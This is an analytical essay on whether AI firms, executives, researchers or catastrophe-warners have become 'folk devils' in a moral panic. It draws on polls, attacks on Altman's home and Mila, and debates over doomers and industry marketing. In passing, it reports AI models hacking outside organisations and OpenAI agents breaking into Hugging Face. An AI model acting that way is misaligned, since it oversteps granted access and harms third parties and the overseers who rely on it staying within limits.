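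Goldberg makes a better point in passing when he says that for someone worried about what AI will do to their job or to American society, it makes "a certain amount of sense" to take it out on data centres. If so, some of the anger about water at planning meetings is really about those larger worries. The data centre would then be a symptom in Garland's sense, standing for a problem that no council can vote on. This is plausible, but Goldberg doesn't show how many opponents it describes, and someone who fears for their job may also have a higher electricity bill.

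Luccioni and LaCroix use "moral panic" only for the fear of imagined future systems, not for opposition to data centres. They call the campaigns for data-centre moratoria a "direct political reaction" to the strain on power grids and water supplies. Goldberg uses "moral panic" for quite different worries.

Goldberg never says who the folk devil is. Most of the local dispute is about technical risks, as with Cohen's "mad cow" case, though Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, has come close to making it a moral one. In November 2025 he boasted about a $40 billion investment by Google. By the time of Goldberg's column he had told ABC that the technology companies "dug their own grave" and got "the backlash they deserve". Saying they deserve it condemns them, but the offence Abbott had in mind, failing to win over local communities, is fairly mild. A company can also address the complaint by paying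 for a power line or choosing another site, whereas the Mods had no comparable way of satisfying Dr Simpson, the Margate magistrate.

### Oligarchs, elites and tech bros

The language used about executives is harsher than that used about buildings. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, writes of "tech oligarchs" who are counting on a "wholesale rewriting of our social and economic foundations". Wilkins refers to "billionaire overlords". On the right, Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet* describes a widespread sense that "tech and finance elites want to run the country by proxy".

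The left and the right both contrast ordinary people with a small, rich group above them, but they accuse that group of different things. According to Blaze Media, the left has long objected to corporate power, while the right became suspicious after years of arguments over social media censorship and companies that pursued environmental and social causes. Cohen's Cleveland case shows that a moral panic can continue despite that kind of disagreement. Even so, a conservative who thinks Silicon Valley silenced him and a socialist who thinks it is buying the government may agree on little beyond who is to blame.

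"Oligarch" is partly a factual claim. It means someone whose wealth gives them political power, and people can argue about whether it applies to a particular person. "Tech bro" is closer to Cohen's folk devils because it describes manners and character. People use it for both the founder of a company worth billions and an arrogant 25-year-old programmer.

Respondents to the CNBC poll don't seem to have judged the executives by their wealth, though one might expect hostility to oligarchs to fall hardest on the richest. Musk has about $890 billion and Pichai about $1.3 billion, according to Forbes estimates printed in Financial Express's report on the poll, yet slightly more young people distrusted Pichai. Nadella, whose fortune is roughly the same as Pichai's, did best of the nine. Nine people are too few to settle the question, and they differ in more than wealth.

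In a social media post in August 2026, Amodei explained the public's negative view of AI as "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He thinks ordinary people always suspect that companies, governments and the technology industry are "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that AI is just the latest instance. He has an interest in saying so, because this explanation spreads the blame over many institutions besides his own, but it fits the evidence that some of his critics had probably never heard of his product.

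### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an exterior gate. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that within an hour he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and with attempted arson. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) announced federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, and alleged that he had travelled from Texas to kill Altman. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports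 that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing.

Investigators say that the man accused of attacking Sam Altman was carrying a document that named technology leaders, advocated violence and warned of "our impending extinction". If that is right, this is a rare case in which fear of an AI catastrophe, rather than of job losses or water shortages, led someone to attack a particular person. His lawyers attribute the attack to a mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. Both explanations could be true, since someone in a mental health crisis can still act on a fear of AI.

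That weekend somebody fired a shot from a moving car outside the same house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, an offence of carelessness. An unrelated accident on the same street can easily look like a second attack and the start of a pattern, much as one overturned boat was reported as "boats" in 1964.

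Other incidents have involved people with far less power than Altman. A few days before the firebombing, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had backed a data centre in his district, and left a note that read "no data centers". The Verge reports that a Princeton University database lists a handful of other notable cases of threats and harassment against local officials over AI in recent years. In one, masked protesters went to the home of a utility board member in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and one of them allegedly smashed a printer on the lawn.

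Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found "no clear trend" of AI-related violence. We can't infer much about the attitudes of a country of over 300 million people from a handful of acts, and a violent person may act on a belief that almost nobody shares. Other people's reactions are more informative. After the firebombing, AI safety groups quickly distanced themselves, while some users of X called the attack "justified", according to Duffy of CNN. One called the attacker a hero and put him alongside Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. These posts are clear cases of moral hostility towards an AI executive, but they are only a few posts on a very large website.

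A poll about the Thompson killing gives some idea of how many people will excuse violence against an executive. Emerson College Polling's *23% of Voters Consider Themselves Supporters of the Democratic Socialists of America* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of 1,000 likely voters surveyed on 16 and 17 August thought the killer's actions were acceptable, and 72 per cent thought them unacceptable. Among voters under 30, 39 per cent thought them acceptable. But Thompson ran a health insurer, not an AI company. The overall share was also the same in December 2024, and the share among under-30s was two points higher then. So a considerable number of young Americans were willing to excuse the killing of an executive before anger about AI reached its present level. Someone who cheers an attack on Altman may be expressing an older resentment of the rich.

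Altman responded with a blog post saying he sympathised with anti-technology feeling but that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. He also appeared to put part of the blame on critical journalism, a few days after *The New Yorker* had published a long investigation of him. He was entitled to ask for calm after someone tried to burn his house, but if investigating a powerful man counts as inciting violence against him, very little criticism of executives would be acceptable.

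### Is this just politics?

Critics of the companies can reply that private firms are making decisions that affect everyone's work, electricity and public services. Objecting to this is what citizens in a democracy are supposed to do, and is no more a moral panic than objecting to a tax. The AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power* makes this case at length. Its researchers think people spend too much time asking whether ChatGPT is useful, and should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society.

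The researchers argue that few firms have the data, computing power and money to build the largest models. In 2023, they say, newer companies seemed ready to upset the market, but two years later the leading names were mostly the same, and some of the newcomers depended on the old giants, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic. Cloud companies gain from the demand for data centres even if AI itself disappoints. They also argue that AI tends to strengthen whoever deploys it, such as an employer or a government agency, against the people subject to its decisions, who often can't see how it works or opt out. The researchers approve of the antitrust cases in which the US government proved that Google maintains illegal monopolies.

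Every step of that argument can be checked, its remedy is a change in the law, and it doesn't require the executives to be bad people. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It describes AI as a project held together by financiers, infrastructure and relationships among powerful people, and argues that anyone who wants accountability should aim at this network "instead of at individual players". A folk devil would hinder that effort, because if the public came to believe that the trouble was Sam Altman's character, OpenAI could replace him and carry on.

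The reply is largely right about the arguments but less so about the wording. Vertesi and colleagues also use the term "tech oligarchs". The AI Now Institute says that the oligarchs are counting on rewriting society's foundations, which attributes one grand intention to rivals who regularly sue and insult each other. Such wording could easily lead a reader to picture them as a gang acting together.

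A correct criticism can also demonise its target. Showing that the companies are too powerful answers the charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't settle whether people have cast their leaders as devils. How critics behave when the facts change would settle that. Somebody engaged in ordinary politics should be satisfied, or at least quieter, if a company loses its monopoly or pays for its own power lines, while somebody who believes in a folk devil will treat each concession as another trick. Amodei thinks that the public already reacts roughly in this second way and that no publicity campaign could improve the industry's image, although he suggests that "actually curing cancer" might.

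### Firms and executives against the five tests

The firms are only partly recognisable. In the Verasight survey, 90 per cent of adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51 per cent of Claude, but knowing a product's name doesn't give people a picture of the company behind it. Awareness also varies by group, and researchers at Caltech found that it was 25.5 percentage points higher for Nvidia among men than among women. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are more recognisable because many people know their faces. The rest of the nine are mainly recognisable as technology billionaires, but a recognisable type is enough for a folk devil, as it was with the Mods, whom people didn't need to know by name.

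People who morally condemn the firms mostly accuse them of specific conduct, such as polluting a neighbourhood or using authors' work without permission. Some people also condemn the executives as human beings, as those who called an alleged firebomber a hero certainly did. On this test the firms are a marginal case. The executives meet it in the eyes of a minority, but the polls don't show how large that minority is.

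The executives fit the stereotyping test better than any other test. Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Altman run very different businesses and disagree in public about AI, but the shares of young people who distrusted them differed by about two percentage points. The question offered only "trust" and "don't trust", which may have hidden some differences in opinion. The firms also pass the stereotyping test, though less clearly. People who cannot tell six companies apart must be describing them all in much the same way, but Slingshot's respondents seem to have had no strong description of any of them.

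AI companies and their leaders both represent wider problems. Wilkins attributes the executives' poor ratings to worries about privacy, the decay of once-useful websites and the erosion of democracy, all of which predate chatbots. The firms' data centres attract anger about jobs and electricity bills, and Amodei describes the whole industry as the latest focus of a decades-old distrust.

Neither the AI companies nor their leaders are weak. The firms have lawyers, press offices and lobbyists. In August 2026, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word manifesto to answer the industry's pessimists, and newspapers covered it. The Margate offenders could not have expected such coverage for a reply of their own. TechCrunch's AI editor, Russell Brandom, predicted that people would ignore the manifesto because they already disliked Zuckerberg.

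## Are researchers, or the people who warn of catastrophe, the folk devil?

AI scientists and the campaigners who want to slow or stop AI seem more promising candidates for the folk devil than Mark Zuckerberg, because they have far less power to answer their critics. People who dislike AI blame the researchers for building it, while people who want more of it, faster, blame those who warn of catastrophe for frightening the public. A few scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio in Montréal, have both helped build AI and warned about it.

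### Smashed windows in Montréal

Late on Tuesday 15 September 2026, police on patrol in Montréal found several smashed windows and a lot of graffiti at an office of Mila, the AI research institute that Bengio founded. Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* reports that about ten people took part and that officers arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby. According to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026), the vandalism happened hours before a large AI conference that Mila helped organise.

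Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, adds that the vandals also hit a nearby building belonging to an AI company, and that police released the woman without conditions. His headline is stronger than the police account, which mentions only windows and spray paint. He also opens with "anxiety over an AI doomsday" and presents the damage as a microcosm of popular feeling against AI, but the police gave no motive. The slogan "burn the data centers" could equally come from someone who fears extinction or someone angry about electricity or surveillance. On another Montréal building, Luccioni and LaCroix photographed the anarchists' circled A beside "FUCK AI", so at least some of the city's graffiti seems to have little to do with an AI doomsday.

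If the vandals did fear a catastrophe, Mila was an odd target. *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Bengio had stepped down as its scientific director in March 2025 to launch LawZero, a non-profit laboratory. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, has said that catastrophic risks must be taken seriously. In an interview for 98.5 FM's *Est-ce une réelle menace pour l'humanité?*, she called for regulation and said the danger lay in American attempts to build systems that surpass humans. The vandals may have agreed with her about that, or may not have known her view.

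Applying one description to an institute, a chatbot company and a data center is typical of stereotyping. But the actions of ten people with spray paint don't show what the public thinks of scientists.

### Do people separate scientists from companies?

People in advanced economies have more confidence in universities and research institutions than in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked people about their confidence in various institutions to do this. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) gives the sample as over 48,000 people in 47 countries. In advanced economies, 50 per cent had high confidence in universities and research institutions and 15 per cent had low confidence, compared with 30 per cent and 36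 per cent for big technology companies. In emerging economies, high confidence was almost equal, at 58 per cent for universities and 55 per cent for the companies.

An American poll from May 2026 had a similar result. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54 per cent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, more than trusted any other group. Only 13 per cent trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34 per cent trusted them "not at all". The word "independent" excludes scientists on a company's payroll, who build the most capable models.

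Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked about "AI scientists" without that adjective, and the answers were less favorable. In February 2025, American adults rated AI scientists 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness and scientists in general 3.56. The gap on competence was smaller, at 3.65 to 3.91. AI scientists scored lowest, at 2.33, on whether their work avoids unintended consequences, so respondents apparently thought they were competent but not careful enough.

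That is a criticism, and carelessness with other people's lives can be a serious moral fault. But 2.97 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, which is hard to describe as hostility. The criticism also isn't very partisan, since political ideology explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 31 per cent for climate scientists in 2023.

Walter and colleagues say the negative ratings reflect "more than just a passing moral panic", since they didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, but one year is a short time in which to rule out a passing panic. A better reason to doubt that there was a panic about AI scientists is that hardly anyone seems to have been very angry with them.

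Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked more directly about morality. They surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, and 61 per cent supported research involving AI. About 26 per cent agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits, and nearly half disagreed. Only 24 per cent thought that creating it was a matter of right and wrong. Some of those who think creating AI is wrong may well think badly of the researchers, but people can hold that view without thinking the researchers wicked.

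None of these surveys asked whether scientists or companies should take the blame when AI harms someone. Eom and colleagues came closest by asking about the machine itself, and 65 per cent agreed that generative AI systems "should be held responsible" for the consequences of their decisions. It's hard to know what respondents meant, since an AI system can't pay a fine, and they may have been thinking of its makers.

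### "Paid to be doomers"

The people who warn of catastrophe get much harsher treatment than the researchers, at least from their opponents. The usual insult is "doomer", which internet users had earlier applied to people who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation.

Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is an early and influential case against the people who warn of catastrophe. Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, called the alarm a moral panic and explained it with a story that economists tell about Prohibition in the United States. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was evil, and bootleggers wanted to ban it because they could then sell it illegally at a profit. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are the people who sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone, and the bootleggers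 are those who would gain from regulation, such as executives who want protection from smaller competitors.

He also attacked the sincere believers, writing that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult" and comparing it with older movements that expected the end of the world. He wrote that professional AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers".

The claims about money can be checked. Many people who study AI risk are paid to do so, and some rules would favour large firms. Luccioni and LaCroix, who share little of Andreessen's politics, also argue that licensing and costly compliance could shut out smaller developers. They add that talk of catastrophe works as marketing, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. The strongest evidence for the marketing claim concerns warnings from inside the companies.

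But a salary doesn't show that somebody is wrong or insincere. Doctors, for example, are paid to find diseases. Andreessen's test would also count against him, since he stands to make a great deal of money if AI companies prosper. And money is a poor explanation for the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers.

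One could also test the word "cult" by looking for a leader whom members obey or a penalty for leaving, but Andreessen relied mainly on the resemblance between fear of AI catastrophe and other apocalyptic beliefs. Many AI researchers also take the risk seriously. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. People who answer surveys may worry more than those who don't, but far too many experts share this concern to call it fringe.

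Andreessen's language became harsher that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". The manifesto also says that "our enemies are not bad people" but bad ideas, although it more or less accuses people who would slow AI down of murder.

In August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Donald Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that doomers had predicted a single model would improve itself until it was far ahead of all the others, but that the leading models performed at similar levels.

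Sacks's factual claim was fair against anyone who had forecast such a runaway model by mid-2025, but many of those he called doomers had not. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, was the best-known scenario of that year, and it put the runaway stage in 2027. Sacks attributed one prediction to the whole group and declared the group refuted.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI, complained in a podcast interview in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". He objected to the warnings' effect on the public, the industry and governments, which is separate from whether they are true.

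### Following the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has made the most detailed case that the warnings come from an organised lobby. She calculated in 2023 that organisations concerned with existential risk from AI had received about half a billion dollars in grants from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Much of it came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. She also reported that campaigners had tested different wordings on the public to see which won the most support for restrictions.

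This work is useful because readers who see six institutes quoted in an article ought to know if the same donor funds them all. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy's money was also supporting AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies, which is a legitimate concern for voters.

Defenders reply that Open Philanthropy published its grants, that donors fund what they already believe in, and that every serious campaign tests its slogans. The other side also has money. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees that began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules for AI.

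Weiss-Blatt's evidence shows who funded the warnings, but her vocabulary often implies that the people giving them are manufacturing fear. Her phrase "panic-as-a-business" doesn't allow for an employee who is underpaid and frightened. A reader can't use a funding database to distinguish that employee from someone who is manufacturing fear.

### The TESCREAL critique

The hostility also comes from people who distrust the companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out their case in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). Google had forced Gebru out in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements look forward to transforming humanity with technology. Rationalists here are members of an internet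 community devoted to clearer thinking, where much early discussion of AI risk took place. Longtermists give great weight to the interests of people who may live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people, money and a vision of utopia, and have their roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the people racing to build artificial general intelligence and the people warning that it could kill everyone are mostly on the same side, because both think it would be the most important invention in history. They would rather engineers built modest systems with a defined purpose, which people can test for safety.

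Several parts of this account can be checked, and some are well supported. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of the British Eugenics Society. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded AI risk research and invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

The acronym becomes a problem when readers use it to describe a person. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), objects that it groups people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already likened it to a conspiracy theory in a 2023 essay. Their comparison is unfair to the historical research, but it is understandable. Someone who joined a protest after reading about OpenAI's agents may never have heard of cosmism, and we can't infer their opinions from Huxley's.

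### Do a few violent people represent the movement?

Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay, before anyone had attacked an AI executive's home, that believing billions may die could, in principle, justify almost anything. He warned that some believers were prepared to accept a lot of violence to prevent a catastrophe.

He had some grounds for this. That March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher most closely associated with the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, had written in *Time* that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". After an outcry, Yudkowsky replied that he was describing how states might enforce a treaty, and that he opposed violence by individuals. The distinction is real, since most people who want the police to carry guns don't want their neighbours to shoot burglars, but an angry or unwell reader could miss it.

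Critics have since had cases to cite. US authorities have linked the Zizians, a tiny group that came out of the rationalist community, to several killings between 2022 and early 2025, and press reports often called them a rationalist cult. They are poor representatives of that community, because they left it and regarded its organisations as corrupt. In 2019 several of them were arrested while protesting against rationalist organisations.

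In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a possible threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI's members said he had assaulted one of them and renounced non-violence. They had cut off his access to money, told the police and warned the companies' security teams. AI safety groups also disowned the firebombing of Sam Altman's house in April 2026.

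An organisation can easily disown an attack, so its statements are weak evidence about its members. Reporting a colleague to the police and alerting the companies it is protesting against is much better evidence. Talk of extinction could still make violence more likely, even if every organisation behaved impeccably, and critics are entitled to raise that possibility. But they are wrong to treat the attacker as the one who finally said what the others were thinking.

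Wilkins's article on Mila sympathizes with the vandals and makes the same leap. He thinks people whom politicians ignore will take matters into their own hands, and so he treats ten unidentified people as speaking for the public.

### Is there a second panic, about the people who warn?

If the fear of AI is a moral panic, the reaction to people who voice that fear could be one too. It includes talk of cults and a charge of murder, which is language typical of a moral panic, and Andreessen and Sacks act as its moral entrepreneurs.

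There is no consensus against the people who warn of catastrophe, however, because large parts of the American public agree with them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults polled in September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. Campaigners who want to slow AI down are therefore in the mainstream, but a group like Stop AI is still well outside it, since very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI completely.

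Events have also made the warnings harder to dismiss as science fiction. In October 2026 Bengio and Hinton signed an international letter asking for stronger containment of AI models, including denying internet access to those capable of hacking. Karadeglija (2026), in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed by then that their models had hacked outside organisations. None of this proves that extinction is likely, but it makes it hard for opponents to convince the public that the signatories are a doomsday sect.

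"Second panic" is therefore too strong a term. Investors, some officials and some academic critics are campaigning against the people who warn of catastrophe, but they disagree about what is wrong with them.

### How the two groups fare on the five tests

Researchers don't fit the role of folk devil well. Nothing in the surveys suggests that people picture AI scientists as the familiar mad scientist. Respondents think they are competent and rather incautious, and only a minority regard their work as wrong. Mila's attackers did treat a research institute as a symbol of data centres, and perhaps of much else. But the institute has some protection, because it has federal backing and a chief executive whom radio stations invite to speak. A doctoral student who works there has less, though nobody seems to have singled one out.

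The people who warn of catastrophe come much closer to being the folk devil than researchers do. The "doomer" is a recognisable type, at least among those who follow arguments about technology, and the fiercest critics of doomers condemn them morally. Of the tests for a folk devil, they pass the one for stereotyping most clearly, because the same word covers people with very different views. It is applied to Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down AI development, and to Bengio, who runs a laboratory that is looking for a safer way to develop AI. It can also cover somebody who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster and would like more inspections.

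Critics also treat the people who warn of catastrophe as a sign of a wider problem. Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics" as names for a campaign of demoralisation that he says has lasted six decades. Gebru and Torres see the same people as a symptom of eugenics and of billionaires' fantasies about the future. Both are very clear examples of what Garland describes, in which a group is read as a sign of what has gone wrong with society, though the two sets of critics would strongly reject each other's diagnosis.

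The researchers and others who warn of catastrophe mostly aren't weak enough to be Cohen's soft target, who has no access to public debate. Hinton and Bengio can get a letter into the national press, and Moskovitz can pay for an institute. Their opponents have had more money and an ally in the White House, but people like Hinton still take part in public debate regularly. The volunteers in a small protest group are more exposed. They have no prizes or wealthy donors behind them, and when a former member makes threats, they have to explain that they aren't like him.

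## What if the accused raise the alarm themselves?

In Cohen's account of 1964, the folk devil and the moral entrepreneur were different people. Harold Gurden campaigned against the teenagers at the seaside as hooligans, and the Rockers among them did not warn the public about themselves.

With AI, the people treated as folk devils are often also the ones raising the alarm. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models, and he is one of the best-known people warning that such models could lead to catastrophe. In May 2023 he and the head of OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the young Americans who distrust him may have got the idea that AI is dangerous from people like him.

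Many critics think the executives' warnings are self-serving. They could mean only that the warnings help the companies, or that the companies issue them for that reason. The second claim is much harder to prove, and critics often move from one to the other without noticing.

### The inverted panic

Luccioni and LaCroix call the panic about AI an "inversion" of the usual kind because its main promoters are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the frontier companies. They warn that their own product may endanger humanity while asking for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build it before China does.

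Luccioni and LaCroix think the companies gain from raising the alarm in several ways, the first being that the warnings serve as proof of their technology's power. Serazio (2026) jokes about this inference in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

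The critics' best example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* reports that OpenAI held it back in 2019 as too dangerous, then released it anyway, and that the only result was more curiosity about the company. In April 2026 Anthropic likewise limited its Mythos model to a few vetted companies. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. Soon afterwards OpenAI restricted access to a security tool of its own.

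Mythos is a weaker example than GPT-2 because it had found previously unknown security flaws in several operating systems, which is a good reason for a company to be careful about who gets it. Danger is also an unreliable sign of usefulness. OpenAI's agents needed real skill to break into Hugging Face, but a business that wants help with its email would prefer software that stays within the limits it was given.

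### Money, rules and distraction

Investors are the obvious audience for a company's claim that its technology is enormously powerful. In early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public. Both were then warning about AI that designs its own successors, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, said their talk of a slowdown sounded like "pre-IPO marketing".

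The timing proves little, since these companies have been issuing warnings and raising money for years, and the two will often coincide. Later in the year Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 after all, because the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment". Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, saw self-interest in that too. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he argued that the delay strengthens the story of a technology so powerful that it needs extraordinary precautions. If filing for a share sale and postponing one can both be read as marketing, neither is good evidence that a company is marketing itself.

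Burry also thinks a slowdown would protect the leading American companies from Chinese and open-source competitors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and the French AI researcher Yann LeCun have made similar accusations. Luccioni and LaCroix make a version of the same point when they worry about costly licences.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is an awkward case for this theory. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, treat it as an example of how fear of an AI catastrophe shapes policy, and say it would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic offered only cautious support, after legislators had weakened it. The governor vetoed the bill. The alarm also leads to proposals for rules the companies don't want, though they may well want rules that hinder their rivals.

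The last alleged benefit is distraction. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that while people debate whether a future system will escape control, they neglect questions about who owns the data, who uses up the water and who gets the profits. The debate also makes political disputes look like engineering problems, in which the companies' staff are the experts. Bender described the companies as saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.

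Bareis and colleagues make a scholarly version of this argument. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones we have now. But they selected papers that focused mainly on existential risk, so we would expect most to say little about other subjects.

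*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. People who were shown headlines about catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. An experiment with headlines can't show how legislators divide their limited time, though.

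### The comparison with tobacco

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, compares AI companies with cigarette manufacturers. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research rather than attack the findings directly, which let them argue for decades that the evidence was too weak to justify regulation.

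Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a different way to avoid regulation. They talk about an enormous future danger, which makes current problems such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small, and present themselves as the only people able to control it. He says even the nuclear industry, which does risk catastrophes, always played them down.

His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, but none of the executives who signed it paused. In a speech that September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the May statement's warning of extinction. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules American companies had drawn up. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

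The failure to pause looks bad for Musk, who founded his own AI company that year. For the others, it is also consistent with each being willing to stop only if everyone did. Von der Leyen may have wanted weaker rules for other reasons, such as European competitiveness.

Kayser-Bril also states that official documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. But at least one American document, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans extinct, though it advised that such worries should have little effect on current policy. So officials had heard of the idea before the companies began to promote it. They took it much more seriously afterwards, but by then they had also seen ChatGPT.

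Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a plan. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. This accusation is more believable than one of conspiracy, and it could be true even if the executives believe the story.

The comparison fails in one important respect. The cigarette companies avoided admitting that their product killed people, partly because an admission could ruin them in court. An AI executive who says his product might kill everyone makes that admission in advance, and if one of his systems does serious harm, the victims' lawyers can quote him.

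### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that fear of AI isn't only a sales technique, because people with no AI to sell are no less afraid. He cites a later survey by Grace and colleagues, mostly of academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. He also gives Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as examples. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

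Alexander overstates the independence of Hinton, who worked at Google, but resigning is itself informative. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", probably gave up millions.

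These cases are good evidence that the people involved mean what they say, and they show that the fear didn't begin as marketing. But we can't tell from them why Altman or Amodei repeats it, because an executive can use a fear that other people sincerely hold.

Alexander has better evidence for Amodei in particular. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a disaster with superintelligent AI. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival organisations could cooperate on safety. He can hardly have invented the worry to sell Claude, but he may talk about it more, or at different times, because he now has something to sell.

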